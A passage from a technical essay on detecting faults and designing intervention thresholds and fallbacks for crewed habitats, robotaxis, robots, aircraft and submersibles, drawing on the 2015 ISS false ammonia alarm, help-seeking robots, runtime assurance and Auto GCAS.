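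Detection rates like these are weak evidence of how well a detector would catch problems that the researchers did not think to test. Calibration can also hide a fault. Munn and colleagues used three one-minute runs of the real robot to set their detector's thresholds, which removes constant differences between the simulation and the machine. If a bearing were already worn during those runs, the detector would treat the wear as normal.

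### The ammonia alarm of 14 January 2015

On the ISS, water loops inside the modules carry heat to exchangers, where it passes to ammonia loops outside. If the barrier in an exchanger breaks, high-pressure ammonia can enter the water and then the cabin, where it can kill within seconds. Each water loop has an accumulator, a tank whose level rises if extra fluid enters the loop. Ammonia is the only fluid that could get in (NASA, 2018), so a sudden rise means a leak if the reading is correct.

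Engineers automated the detection of ammonia leaks in 2012. According to Tobias and McMillan, no other toxic release on the station sets off an automatic alarm, so crews learn to assume that an unexplained toxic alarm means ammonia.

The alarm came at 2:49 a.m. Houston time and pointed to a heat exchanger in the Node 2 module. Software immediately turned off the fans and closed the vents between modules. It also shut down one of the two cooling loops, according to a NASA statement (2015). After the dust alarms, the station's commander, Barry Wilmore, had reminded his crew that the next alarm might be real. He remembers briefly thinking "Well, that can't be right" before he shouted for masks.

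The early evidence was contradictory. CBS News' *Computer glitch briefly triggers fears of ISS ammonia leak* (2015) reports that controllers briefly called off the evacuation. They then saw a slight rise in cabin pressure, which gas leaking into the cabin would cause, and sent the crew back to the Russian segment. Engineers later suspected that shutting down equipment had caused the rise. A safety response can therefore produce readings that seem to confirm the alarm. Warming cabin air by 1°C, for instance, raises its pressure by about 0.3 kPa without any gas coming in.

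By then, Mission Control had begun to doubt the leak. Bergin (2015), in *ISS ammonia leak alarm suspected as false sensor indication*, quotes its message to Wilmore that sensor problems, data relays and thermal effects might have combined "in the exact wrong way". Several checks, none of them sufficient alone, gradually ruled out a leak:

| Check | Result | What it left uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Air in the Russian segment | No ammonia | The air in the sealed US segment |
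| Other telemetry | No confirming signs of a leak | Whether the other data were reliable |
| Restarting a pump in the internal cooling loop | Consistent with no leak | Why the alarm had sounded |
| Switching the suspect data unit off and on | The false reading disappeared | The air in the US segment, still unmeasured |
| Air in the US segment, tested by astronauts in masks | No ammonia | Why the unit had failed |

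The procedures treat anything below 30 parts per million as no ammonia. NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2015) puts the last check at about 2:06 p.m., more than 11 hours after the alarm.

The faulty data unit was a multiplexer-demultiplexer. SpaceNews quotes William Gerstenmaier, then a senior NASA official, as saying that the unit's output "just happened to match" a pressure increase in the accumulator. According to NASA's book, engineers had not considered this failure credible. Diagnostic software built on their list of credible faults could have matched the reading to an ammonia leak, but the list would not have included the true cause.

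Missing data can be just as dangerous. In a training exercise in April 2013, another data unit of this type had stopped communicating before a simulated leak began. Controllers could see cabin pressure rising but could not tell which of the two ammonia loops was leaking. After hearing nothing from the crew, they vented both loops into space, which they could not have undone on the real station.

### A prototype for gathering evidence

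A crew on the way to Mars would have to investigate such an alarm without the controllers who solved the one in 2015. Lopez-Francos and colleagues, a team led from NASA's Ames Research Center, designed their prototype to help. It keeps a ranked list of hypotheses: a real leak, a faulty instrument, or a harmless temperature change. It records each piece of evidence with its source, time, place and quality. It also distinguishes between a measurement that nobody took, one that failed, and one that found no gas, which people could easily confuse under stress.

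A language model talks to the crew and proposes what to check next. Conventional software ranks the hypotheses, so the model cannot make a leak seem less likely by sounding confident. The model also cannot declare the problem solved.

In the demonstration, made-up telemetry set off the alarm. A small talking robot, Reachy Mini, asked the crew whether they had noticed irritation, haze, droplets or odd behaviour from the equipment. Their answers changed the ranking of possible explanations, but the software kept a real leak on the list because such observations cannot rule one out. The software did not allow anyone to go in and look, so a mobile robot went instead. It photographed a mock heat exchanger and returned a simulated ammonia reading of zero.

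A faulty instrument then became the leading explanation. The module still stayed isolated, because clean air beside the exchanger does not prove that the rest of the cabin is safe. A person approved a reset of the mock data unit, and conventional software carried it out. The alarm signal cleared, and a separate simulated reading showed no ammonia.

The design treats actions that gather information differently from actions that change the vehicle:

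| | Crew on board | Nobody on board |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information, such as sending a robot to look | The agent chooses from a fixed list, software checks the request, and the crew confirms if the rules require it | Software may act alone if people authorised the action in advance and it is reversible |
| Changing the vehicle, such as resetting a computer | The crew authorises it, except for emergency responses that people approved beforehand | Software may act alone only if people authorised the action in advance, it is reversible, and it stays within verified limits |

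People on Earth can review the record and give advice, but when the habitat is empty, nobody has clear authority to approve an irreversible action. An operator would have to add a rule for this case.

It can also be hard to separate actions that gather information from actions that change the vehicle. In 2015, controllers learned a lot by restarting a pump and switching the data unit off and on, but both actions also changed the vehicle. The prototype requires crew approval for the reset, which is the safer choice. Designers should classify an action by the worst it could do to the vehicle, even if its only purpose is to learn something.

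This one demonstration did not test whether diagnosis improves. It was also easier than the real event because the correct explanation was on the list from the start. Tests with missing, delayed or conflicting evidence, such as the misleading pressure rise of 2015, have yet to be run.

### When no alarm sounds

The 2015 alarm was false, but it made people investigate. A machine can also leave its operating envelope without any monitor reporting it. Munn and colleagues warn that learned controllers can keep acting with high confidence in conditions they never met in training. If a robotaxi's software misclassifies a closed work zone as open road, nothing prompts the car to slow down or call for help, and its remote team will see a normal status display. Waymo's count of assisted stops is therefore a poor measure of how often a car needed help but did not stop for it.

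Normal operation may not reveal the error either. Suppose a taxi's software uses a friction coefficient of 0.7 when ice has reduced the real value to 0.2. The car can then brake at no more than about 2 m/s². Everyday braking needs only 1.5 m/s², so every ordinary stop goes as predicted and the residual stays close to zero. The error appears only in an emergency, when the car needs to brake at 6 m/s² but can reach only about 2 m/s².

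Detecting an error in the software's picture of the environment requires a signal from a source that does not share the error. For example, a car's software could brake briefly on an empty stretch of road, requesting a deceleration of 3 m/s². If the car decelerates at only 2 m/s², the assumed friction is wrong. The test adds some wear and discomfort, but it reveals the error before the car needs the grip.

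Information from outside the vehicle can help even earlier. A city's list of road closures does not depend on the car's cameras, so a car that detects an open lane where the list shows a closure should slow down and call its remote team. The list may be out of date, which is another reason to involve a person.

A machine can also check whether its actions have the expected effect, as Perseverance does when it measures wheel slip. A habitat can do a similar check by accounting for everything that goes in and out. If people and equipment should have used 4 kg of oxygen in a day but 5 kg is gone, something unknown is taking the other 1 kg, even if the pressure is normal and no alarm has sounded.

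People nearby are another source of information about the environment. Vera recommends treating a spacecraft's crew as "sensors and hypothesis generators", since they may smell or hear something that no instrument measures. A passenger in a self-driving taxi can help in a similar way, although one who trusts the car may assume that it is driving correctly.

For a large fleet, people can also review trips on which nothing seemed to go wrong. If one trip in 1,000 includes an unnoticed departure from the envelope, reviewers would need to check about 3,000 randomly chosen trips for a 95% chance of including at least one such trip. That is feasible for a company providing more than a million rides a month. A lunar base has no fleet to sample, so its designers have to build in the independent measurements before anyone moves in.

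## Setting the point at which to intervene

The intervention threshold is the level of estimated risk or evidence at which a person or an automatic safeguard acts. A taxi that stopped for every odd reading would be useless, but a crew that waited to be certain of a leak might die. The people responsible should work out the threshold beforehand, because there is little time to calculate it in an emergency.

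### The basic rule

Let p be the probability that a hazard is real, L the loss it would cause, C the cost of intervening, and e the chance that intervening averts the loss. Doing nothing costs pL on average. Intervening costs C, plus the loss in the cases where it fails, which averages p(1 − e)L. Intervening is therefore cheaper when

p × e × L > C, or equivalently p > C/(e × L)

Suppose that sealing off a habitat module causes a loss of 1 unit of work, a real leak would cause a loss equivalent to 200 units, and sealing the module prevents the larger loss 80% of the time. Sealing is then worthwhile if the probability of a leak is above 1/(0.8 × 200), or about 0.6%. The crew should therefore seal the module even if they are 99% sure that nothing is wrong.

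Weather forecasters use a version of this rule that assumes protection always works. The Australian weather research centre CAWCR says that in practice users would choose a threshold to suit their own ratio of cost to loss, based on how well past forecasts performed.

Protective action in a habitat or vehicle does not always work. NASA acknowledges in its guidance for crewed spacecraft that a crew or computer cannot detect every catastrophic fault in time, and that recovery is not always possible. If sealing the module averted the loss only 10% of the time, the threshold for intervening would rise to 5%, because most interventions would achieve nothing.

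The cost C has to include any harm the intervention itself can do. NASA attributes the loss of its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 to landing software that responded to spurious sensor signals by shutting down the engine while the lander was still above the surface. The same shutdown would have been routine after touchdown.

### Why most alarms can be false

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 hour out of every 1,000. A detector catches 99% of faults and raises a false alarm in 1% of normal hours. Over 100,000 hours, the results would be:

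| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with a fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal hours | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Of the 1,098 alarms, 99 are real, or about 9%. The detector is right 99% of the time, but faults are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by ten to one. An overseer who knows only the detector's accuracy will badly overestimate the chance that an alarm is real.

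Acting on every alarm may still be right. A 9% chance of a leak is about 14 times the 0.6% threshold, and each response takes 1 unit but saves 14.4 on average (0.09 × 0.8 × 200). If sealing the module took 20 units instead, the threshold would be 12.5%, so the crew should look for more evidence first.

### How people respond to false alarms

This calculation assumes that people keep responding to alarms. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* explains that designers usually set alarm thresholds very low to miss as few critical events as possible. Most of the resulting alarms are false, and operators who lose trust in them respond more slowly or not at all.

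In April 2016, three fishermen drowned off Scotland when their boat flooded. The boat had a flood alarm, but the crew had switched it off because false alarms kept waking them, according to *A Framework for Selecting and Assessing Wearable Sensors*. Hospital staff also silence or ignore alarms. *Detecting False Alarms by Analyzing Alarm-Context Information* cites studies in which 80% to 99% of alarms were false or clinically insignificant.

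How far false alarms reduce compliance is less certain. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* describes an experiment in which people ignored hazard warnings whether they were fairly reliable or not. Some earlier driving studies found that compliance fell as false alarms increased, while others found little difference.

Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, add compliance to the weather forecaster's calculation. If people act on only a share q of warnings, the average cost after a warning is qC + (1 − q)pL. The effect on a habitat's alarm can be large. Compare the detector above with a stricter one that catches only 90% of faults but raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal hours. Suppose the crew respond to 80% of alarms from the first and 95% from the second:

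| Detector | Real alarms | False alarms | Saving if crew always respond | Saving with actual responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 99 | 999 | 14,700 | 11,800 |
| Strict | 90 | 100 | 14,200 | 13,500 |

The sensitive detector performs better if people respond to every alarm, but the strict one prevents more harm once they start ignoring alarms. The response rates are invented, and designers would have to measure them. False alarms do not make an automatic safeguard less likely to respond, so it can use a lower threshold than a person, provided that its action is reversible and causes little disruption.

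### Repeated readings

Designers can reduce false alarms without raising the limit by requiring more than one reading. *NASA's False Alarm Mitigation Techniques* describes doing this by taking a vote among results or by combining successive measurements.

Suppose the detector above takes two independent readings and sounds an alarm only if both indicate a fault. The chance of a false alarm in a normal hour falls from 1% to 0.01%, while the chance of catching a fault falls only from 99% to 98%. About 91% of alarms would be real.

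The improvement depends on the readings being independent. Now suppose that a tenth of the false alarms come from a faulty data unit, which gives the same wrong answer every time:

| Readings required | Alarms that are real, independent errors | Alarms that are real, faulty data unit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 91% | 48% |
| 3 | 99.9% | 49% |

At most about half of the faulty unit's alarms are real, however many readings the software takes. The false ammonia alarm of 2015 came from such a unit, so taking more readings would only have repeated the error.

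Adding sensors helps less than their number suggests if they share a cause of failure. Melcher, Cruz and colleagues (2015), in *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, analysed a trigger that would tell a rocket's crew to abort the launch if tank pressure stayed below a limit for a set period. The trigger used four sensors and three flight computers. In their example, which used partly fictitious failure rates, every leading cause of a false alarm or a missed emergency was a fault that disabled several components together, and the chance of independent failures coinciding was negligible. Loose cables, vibration and software errors can all cause such shared faults.

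The trigger's reliability also depends on how the software combines the readings. In the same example, normal pressure is 40 psi (pounds per square inch), and the trigger activates when the average of the four sensors falls below 25 psi. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the average is 30 psi and there is no false alarm. But if the real pressure has dropped to 20 psi and one sensor sticks at its maximum of 60 psi, the average is also 30 psi, and the trigger misses the emergency. Using the median instead of the average would avoid this error.

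### Cumulative sums

An alarm that requires several high readings in a row can miss a small, persistent fault, because noise will push some readings back below the limit. The cumulative sum described earlier is better at detecting such faults, but designers have to choose the total that triggers the alarm.

In the carbon dioxide example, the readings scattered by 0.1 mmHg, the allowance for noise was 0.05 and the alarm threshold was 0.5. If the noise is random and follows a bell curve, a standard approximation gives the average time to detect a steady residual of 0.1 mmHg and the average time between false alarms:

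| Alarm threshold | Readings to detect the fault | Readings between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 mmHg | 8 | 340 |
| 0.5 mmHg | 10 | 940 |
| 0.8 mmHg | 16 | 19,000 |

With one reading a minute, a threshold of 0.5 would give a false alarm about every 16 hours. Raising it to 0.8 would delay detection by six minutes but reduce false alarms to about one every 13 days, which is well worth the delay if the fault leaves hours to respond. However, a slowly drifting sensor also pushes up the total, and the total alone doesn't show whether the sensor or the air has changed.

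### Separate levels for preparing, acting and returning to normal

An overseer can prepare for an intervention before deciding whether to carry it out. Preparation usually involves a smaller loss than a full intervention, so it deserves a lower threshold. Suppose that fetching masks and clearing the hatchway means a loss of 0.1 units and raises the chance that sealing the module will work from 60% to 80%. If the leak is real, preparing is worth 0.2 × 200, or 40 units. Preparing is therefore justified whenever p is above 0.25%, well below the 0.6% at which the crew should seal the module. A warning that only prompts someone to look at the data involves an even smaller loss and can come earlier still.

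The threshold for returning to normal should differ from the threshold for intervening. If an alarm starts at 3 mmHg of carbon dioxide and stops as soon as the gas falls below 3, noise of 0.1 mmHg can switch it on and off every few minutes. Designers can require the gas to stay below 2.5 mmHg for half an hour before the habitat returns to normal, although the habitat then spends longer in a restricted state.

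A reading may also be normal only because of the intervention. If a backup remover has brought the carbon dioxide down while the original cause remains, the level will rise again when someone turns the remover off. Returning to normal operation therefore requires evidence that the cause is gone.

### The latest safe moment

Time limits how much evidence people can collect. The latest safe moment to begin a fallback is

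latest safe moment = time to effect − duration of the fallback − margin

A hole of 1 square centimetre in the 100-cubic-metre cabin described earlier lets the pressure fall to 70 kPa in 31 minutes. If moving everyone to the next module and closing the hatch takes 10 minutes, and the crew keep a margin of 6 minutes, they have to start moving within 15 minutes. Detection takes one of those minutes, which leaves 14 to look for the hole. The margin has to cover errors in the other figures and the possibility that the hole grows.

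Melcher and colleagues apply the same standard to a launch abort, counting a response as effective only if it finishes before the failure causes harm.

Before the latest safe moment, waiting is worthwhile only if new information could change the decision. For example, the alarm has a 9% chance of being real, and the threshold for intervening is 0.6%. A gas test that could only raise that chance, or lower it no further than 2%, is no reason to wait, because the crew should seal the module either way. A test that shows for certain whether the alarm is real is worth having, since it avoids a needless intervention 91% of the time, saving 0.91 units on average.

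Even that test may not justify a delay. If waiting five minutes for the result cuts the chance of averting the loss from 80% to 70%, the delay adds 0.09 × 0.1 × 200, or 1.8 units, to the average loss. This is twice what the test saves, so the crew should act first and test afterwards.

The operating plan also has to state what happens if nobody has decided by the latest safe moment. Otherwise the machine will carry on as before, which amounts to accepting the risk.

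### When a machine should ask for help

A machine that is unsure what to do can ask a person, and it needs a threshold for doing so. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, derive one for a robot arm that has failed at a task and must choose a repair. They measure costs in units of one retry. The right repair costs 1, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% and wrong 5%. If a is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is correct, the average costs are

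acting: 11 − 10a
asking: 6 − 1.5a

Asking and acting have the same average penalty when the robot's accuracy, a, is about 0.59. A robot that is right 40% of the time should ask, because the average penalty is 5.4 for asking and 7 for acting. At 80% accuracy it should act, because the penalty is 3 for acting and 4.8 for asking. The threshold is lower when the person is busier, because each question then carries a higher penalty. If that penalty is 6, the robot should ask only when its accuracy is below 24%, and if it is 10, the robot should never ask.

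The robot therefore needs a reliable estimate of its own accuracy, and Pathak and Krishna found that language models are a poor source of one. They tested six small, openly available models that interpret images and text on simulated failures whose causes they had set. One model reported a confidence of 50 out of 100 for every dropped object, and another reported 100. None changed how often it asked for help when the penalty for asking changed. Reordering the options in the prompt could switch a model from almost always declining to give a diagnosis to almost always giving one. Larger models may do better, but a designer should set the threshold from measured accuracy and treat a model's stated confidence as unproven.

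If a machine's sensors have already recorded evidence of what went wrong, it should check them before interrupting a person. In the same study, image classifiers identified why the arm had dropped an object at most 55% of the time, while a classifier using the arm's force sensors was right 99% of the time.

People's answers can also be less useful than designers assume. When the simulated person described what had happened in everyday words instead of using the wording for the cause on the robot's list, one model's success rate after asking fell from 79% to 54%.

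In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) address the e in the basic rule, which is whether help would work. They trained software to request help when a robot was unlikely to make progress alone and a person was likely to be able to help. They compared it with a fixed rule that raised an alert if the robot moved less than 4 centimetres in 12 seconds or explored no new ground in 10 seconds. Twenty people, mostly novices, supervised a four-legged robot outdoors in ten-minute sessions while also checking objects it had detected.

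| | No alerts | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored | 569 m² | 596 m² | 678 m² |
| Alerts per session | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by useful help | – | 47% | 63% |
| Workload score | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

The learned requests were fewer and more useful, and people reported the highest workload when the robot never alerted them. But in this experiment, a missed request led only to lost exploration time. In a habitat, software trained this way might learn not to call a novice who had rarely helped before, even when a life was at risk. For dangerous situations, designers would need to add a fixed rule that the learned software cannot override. They also have to count requests across all the machines one person supervises, since too many can overload that person.

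### Conformal prediction and its limits

Conformal prediction, which an earlier section used to bound errors about wind, can also set the threshold for asking. An early example is KnowNo, which Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) presented in *Robots That Ask For Help*. A language model proposes four possible next steps for a robot, to which the software adds "an option not listed here". The model then gives each option a confidence score. These scores may be badly wrong, so KnowNo calibrates them:

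1. People collect 400 example situations and mark the correct option in each.
2. The software sorts the examples by the score that the model gave to the correct option, from highest to lowest.
3. For a target of 85%, it takes the 341st score as the cutoff, so the correct option reached the cutoff in at least 341 of the 400 examples.
4. In a new situation, it keeps every option that scores at or above the cutoff. If only one is left, the robot carries it out. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

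Suppose the cutoff is 0.3 and someone tells the robot to put "the bowl" in the microwave. If the plastic bowl scores 0.5 and the metal one 0.4, both are above the cutoff, so the robot asks which one to use. Ren and colleagues set the cutoff slightly lower than this method would, to allow for an unlucky choice of examples. The lower cutoff keeps more options, so the robot asks more often.

In tests, the method met its targets and needed 10% to 24% less human help than the alternatives, but it still needed a lot. In one experiment, a robot arm sorted toy food according to preferences it only partly knew. With a target success rate of 75%, it succeeded in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help, but it asked at least one question in 92% of trials.

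The guarantee assumes that new situations come from the same distribution as the examples, that the person answers correctly, and that the robot perceives its surroundings and carries out its actions correctly. If conditions change, the model may score a wrong option highly and the right one below 0.3. Only the wrong option would then remain, and the robot would carry it out without asking.

The guarantee also holds only on average across conditions. If 2% of a car's calibration trips were on ice, a system with a 95% guarantee could fail on every icy trip and still meet its target.

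Newer work still has the first of these limits. *Learning What to Say to Your VLA (2026)* uses conformal prediction to decide when software should reword a robot's instructions, and its proof requires the calibration and test examples to come from the same distribution. *SAFECAST (2026)* notes that developers generally calibrate robots' failure thresholds under the original conditions, and studies whether training and calibrating with deliberately altered examples makes detectors more robust to new conditions.

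Another approach is to train a detector on how uncertainty changes over time. Karli, Shangguan and Fitzgerald (2025), in *INSIGHT*, trained a small network on the uncertainty in a robot model's movement commands, using steps that experts had marked as ones where the robot needed help. The network flagged a need for help in 47% of the steps of failed attempts, compared with 12% for a conformal threshold. It also interrupted successful attempts slightly more often, in 5% of steps rather than 3%. These better results do not solve the problem of unfamiliar conditions, where a learned detector like this has no guarantee.

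Collecting new examples is a practical remedy for a robotaxi company, whose cars meet thousands of difficult situations a week, but emergencies in a habitat are too rare. At the ISS rate of 1.7 urgent incidents a year, collecting 400 would take 235 years. Simulated incidents could supply the missing examples, but the guarantee would then apply to simulated incidents and not necessarily to real ones.

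### When nobody can estimate the probability

The basic rule requires a value for p, and for a new habitat there may be no record to base one on. Overseers can sometimes avoid estimating p by working out how high it would have to be to justify intervening. Suppose an unexplained alarm sounds ten times a year, and each response causes 1 unit of loss. If sealing the module during a real leak prevents 160 units of loss on average, responding to every alarm is worthwhile as long as a real leak occurs at least once every 16 years on average. Engineers may be able to agree that leaks are more common than that even if they disagree about the exact rate.

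Under a precautionary threshold, the machine intervenes whenever the worst case its designers consider plausible would leave it with no safe action, regardless of p. The safety filter described earlier works this way, slowing a car because friction might be 0.2, however unlikely that is. This protects against rare disasters whose probability nobody can estimate, and people can check the rule without trusting a forecast.

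The argument against precaution is that somebody still has to decide what counts as plausible, which requires a judgement about probability. If designers count too much as plausible, the machine can hardly operate, and people may learn to ignore or disable it because it intervenes so often. It is also unclear what precaution requires when both choices are dangerous. A missed failure during a rocket launch can kill the crew, but a needless abort loses the mission and puts the crew through a risky escape. For this reason, Melcher and colleagues calculate bounds on both errors, even though the failure rates are uncertain.

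Expected loss is the better basis for deciding when to intervene if events are frequent enough to measure, as with a taxi fleet's routine requests for help. Precaution is better for a rare, severe hazard if the response sacrifices little and people can reverse it, as with closing a ventilation valve. Venting a cooling loop into space sacrifices a lot and can't be reversed, so a crew should look for independent evidence that the leak is real for as long as they can safely wait.

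## Designing the fallback

A fallback is what a machine does instead of its normal job when a person or an automatic safeguard intervenes. Stopping an aircraft's engines or a habitat's air supply creates a new emergency, so designers first have to establish whether the machine has a safe state and whether it can get there.

### Whether a safe state exists

| Machine | If it stops where it is | Usual fallback |
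|---|---|---|
| Rover on firm ground | Little happens for days, if it can stay warm and charged | Stop and wait for instructions |
| Car in a live lane | Another vehicle may hit it | Pull over if the way is clear, otherwise stop in the lane |
| Aeroplane | It loses the airspeed that holds it up | Keep flying, then land |
| Submersible under ice | It cannot surface, and its battery drains | Return to open water |
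| Crewed habitat | The air becomes unsafe within hours | Run fewer systems, or move the crew to a refuge |

A fallback exposes people to risk on the way to the new state and for as long as the machine stays there. Flaherty (2025) describes guidance from the British Standards Institution, BSI Flex 188, that combines the two risks for automated vehicles. A simple version is

total risk = risk of the manoeuvre + (risk per minute in the new state × minutes until help arrives)

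Suppose a car's main camera fails in a live lane. Braking to a stop there has a 1-in-a-million chance of causing a serious injury, and each minute in the lane adds 5 in a million. Pulling over with the remaining sensors has a risk of 20 in a million, but each minute on the hard shoulder adds only 0.5. These numbers are invented. The totals, in chances per million, are:

| Fallback | Help after 2 minutes | Help after 30 minutes |
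|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | 11 | 151 |
| Pull over | 21 | 35 |

Pulling over is safer if the car would have to wait more than about four minutes for its remote team to clear a fault. If the team can usually clear a fault in two minutes, the car should stay where it is.

The same comparison applies to other machines. Shutting down is best if the machine is stable without power or control and help can arrive before a buffer runs out. People should leave a dangerous place, such as a leaking module, for a refuge if the journey is less risky than staying. A habitat with no refuge has to keep running with reduced functions.

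Continuing in reduced form requires a power system that can still supply the important equipment after some of its parts fail. In NASA's simulated habitat, described earlier, two main switching units could each supply either of two distribution units, so power could still reach both after one switching unit failed. But *Development and Testing of a Vehicle Management System*, by Aaseng, Frank and colleagues, explains that each piece of equipment was connected to only one distribution unit. The failure of a distribution unit could therefore cut off everything on its eight outlets, however well the software set its priorities. With such a layout, designers should connect a fan and its backup to different distribution units.

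### Runtime assurance

Runtime assurance lets people use a controller that nobody can fully verify. Engineers add a simple backup controller that they can verify, and a monitor that decides which of the two is in charge. The monitor repeats these steps many times a second:

1. It receives the main controller's next command.
2. It predicts where that command would leave the machine by the next check, assuming the worst disturbance in the specified range.
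3. It simulates the backup's recovery from that predicted state.
4. If the recovery stays within the limits, the machine carries out the command.
5. If it does not, the backup takes over immediately. The previous check has already shown that recovery from the present state will work.
6. When the danger has passed, the monitor returns control to the main controller.

If the machine starts in a recoverable state and the assumptions hold, the backup will always be able to bring it to safety. This is true whatever the main controller does, so the controller can even be a tired human. The backup can usually recover from only some of the states in the safe set. For example, a backup that can only brake cannot recover when the machine must swerve to stay safe.

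The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) applies this idea to fighter aircraft, where a human pilot is the main controller. When it predicts that the aircraft is about to hit the ground, it takes control, flies clear and hands control back to the pilot (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*).

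A rough calculation shows how late such a system can wait. An aircraft that pulls out of a dive at speed v, with a force of n times its weight, loses a height of about

h = v²(1 − cos γ)/((n − 1)g)

where γ is the angle of the dive. At 250 m/s, 30 degrees and 5 g, it loses about 210 metres. If it first needs a second to roll upright, it falls another 125 metres. With a buffer of 50 metres, the recovery has to begin about 390 metres above the ground, some three seconds before impact.

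A warning to the pilot would have to come earlier. Allowing two seconds for a reaction would raise the height to about 640 metres, and a pilot who was deliberately flying low and about to pull up would often receive a warning they did not need. The F-16 fighter had six manual warning systems before Auto GCAS, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, but the accident rate per flight hour did not change. Pilots often found the warnings annoyingly early and ignored them or switched them off, and an unconscious pilot could not respond at all.

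The designers of Auto GCAS therefore treated needless activation as a safety problem. The FAA VAIL Project's *GCAS Introduction* explains that the system does not activate if it cannot verify its sensor readings, such as the aircraft's orientation, because acting on wrong readings might fly the aircraft into the ground. A second requirement, "Do Not Interfere", keeps it inactive unless a collision is imminent. Edwards Air Force Base's *Keeping the warfighter safe* reports that engineers adjusted the path predictions, recovery manoeuvres and altitude buffers to protect pilots in more situations while reducing needless activations.

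According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g, and his F-16 fell below 4,400 feet (1,340 metres). With less than four seconds left before impact, the aircraft rolled upright, climbed at 5 g and levelled off.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, probably because it is more recent. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 deaths to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground, and estimates that the system can prevent 98% of these. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 74% of all F-16 deaths. These figures come from organisations that helped develop the system, and a count of saves does not show how often it activated needlessly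 or failed to act.

When Auto GCAS inhibits itself, a pilot is normally still flying the aircraft. If a robotaxi's monitor did the same because of doubtful sensor readings, the unverified controller would keep driving with nothing checking it. A driverless vehicle's monitor should instead respond to doubtful readings by slowing or stopping the vehicle.

### The point of no return

For a submersible under ice, the fallback is the journey home, and it is available only while the battery holds enough energy. Suppose the battery stores 10 kWh and each kilometre uses 0.1 kWh in either direction. If d is the distance at which the submersible turns back,

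d = E/(c_out + c_back)

where E is the stored energy and the two c's are the energy used per kilometre on the way out and on the way back. This gives 10/(0.1 + 0.1), or 50 km.

If an unknown current could raise the energy needed for the return to 0.15 kWh per kilometre, the submersible must turn back at 10/(0.1 + 0.15), or 40 km. If it went to 50 km and met that current, its remaining 5 kWh would take it only 33 km, and it would stop 17 km from open water even though nothing had failed. To keep 1 kWh in reserve for a detour, it would have to turn back at 36 km.

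Low energy use on the way out can be misleading. If the same current pushes the submersible along, the outward journey might use only 0.08 kWh per kilometre. At 50 km the submersible would have 6 kWh left instead of the expected 5, and software that assumed the same rate for the return would let it go further. But the return from 50 km would take 7.5 kWh, so it would need to turn back at 43 km. Using less energy than expected on the way out is therefore a reason to check the current.

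Waiting also uses energy. If computers and sensors draw 50 watts, ten hours of waiting for instructions uses 0.5 kWh, enough for more than 3 km of a difficult return. Research teams have lost vehicles under ice, and operators cannot send new instructions to a vehicle that is out of contact. The onboard software should therefore recalculate the turning point throughout the journey from the energy left, the distance home and the most energy the return could plausibly require. It should also be allowed to turn the vehicle back without human approval.

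### Safe mode

A spacecraft that is coasting through space or orbiting a planet can usually do very little for a while safely. In safe mode it turns off its instruments, points its solar panels at the Sun, keeps its heaters and radio working, and waits for people to find the problem. SatNews reported in October 2018 that the Hubble Space Telescope was in safe mode while engineers diagnosed trouble with its gyroscopes, the devices that measure how it is turning.

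One bad reading should not be enough to trigger safe mode. The small-satellite software described in PAN Software's *Fault Management* therefore waits for a signal to appear a set number of times before treating it as a fault. These faults include a critically low battery and excess pressure in the propulsion system. Ground operators can force the software to treat a fault as present or tell it to ignore one. Ignoring a fault is useful when a broken sensor would otherwise return the satellite to safe mode every time operators brought it out.

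Safe mode depends on having spare energy and time. It would not help for long without sunlight, as when the dust storm reached Opportunity in 2018. It is also wrong for some stages of a flight, because a spacecraft that shuts down halfway through the engine burn meant to put it into orbit may fly past the planet. During such a burn, the better fallback is to switch to a backup computer or engine and continue.

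### When contact is lost

A vehicle needs a rule for how long to wait after losing contact with its operators and what to do then. *Data Link Loss Failsafe Trigger*, part of drone maker DeltaQuad's manual, gives a default of 60 seconds, after which the aircraft flies to its landing site. Operators can instead set it to circle where it is, land immediately, terminate the flight or ignore the loss. Submersibles that use the open-source autopilot ArduPilot wait 5 seconds by default.

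The wait before the fallback starts has to be longer than ordinary interruptions and shorter than the time to effect. The fallback also has to suit every likely cause of lost contact, because silence alone does not show which one has occurred. ArduPilot's *GCS Failsafe* lists causes including an operator turning off the control station, a vehicle travelling out of radio range, a power failure at either end, and a disconnected wire. Turning back can restore contact if the vehicle is out of range, but not if the control station has lost power. A response that is safe in open water can also be dangerous elsewhere, since a submersible that rises to look for a signal beneath an ice sheet would get trapped against its underside.

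Gateway's engineers had to prepare for up to 21 days without contact with Earth. Ohi and colleagues describe how its Vehicle Systems Manager would have responded to an unexpected loss of communication. They used the software's planning function to assemble the response from simpler behaviours instead of writing it as one new program.

Suppose the simple behaviours are switching to a second radio, restarting the communications computer, turning the station to point an antenna at Earth, and turning off equipment. Engineers describe what each behaviour requires and what it changes. If the second radio does not restore contact, the planner might choose to turn the station. But turning it would take the solar panels out of full sunlight, so the planner first has to turn off enough equipment to run on less power. With fuller batteries, it could skip that step. A fixed list of commands would need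 a separate branch for each case.

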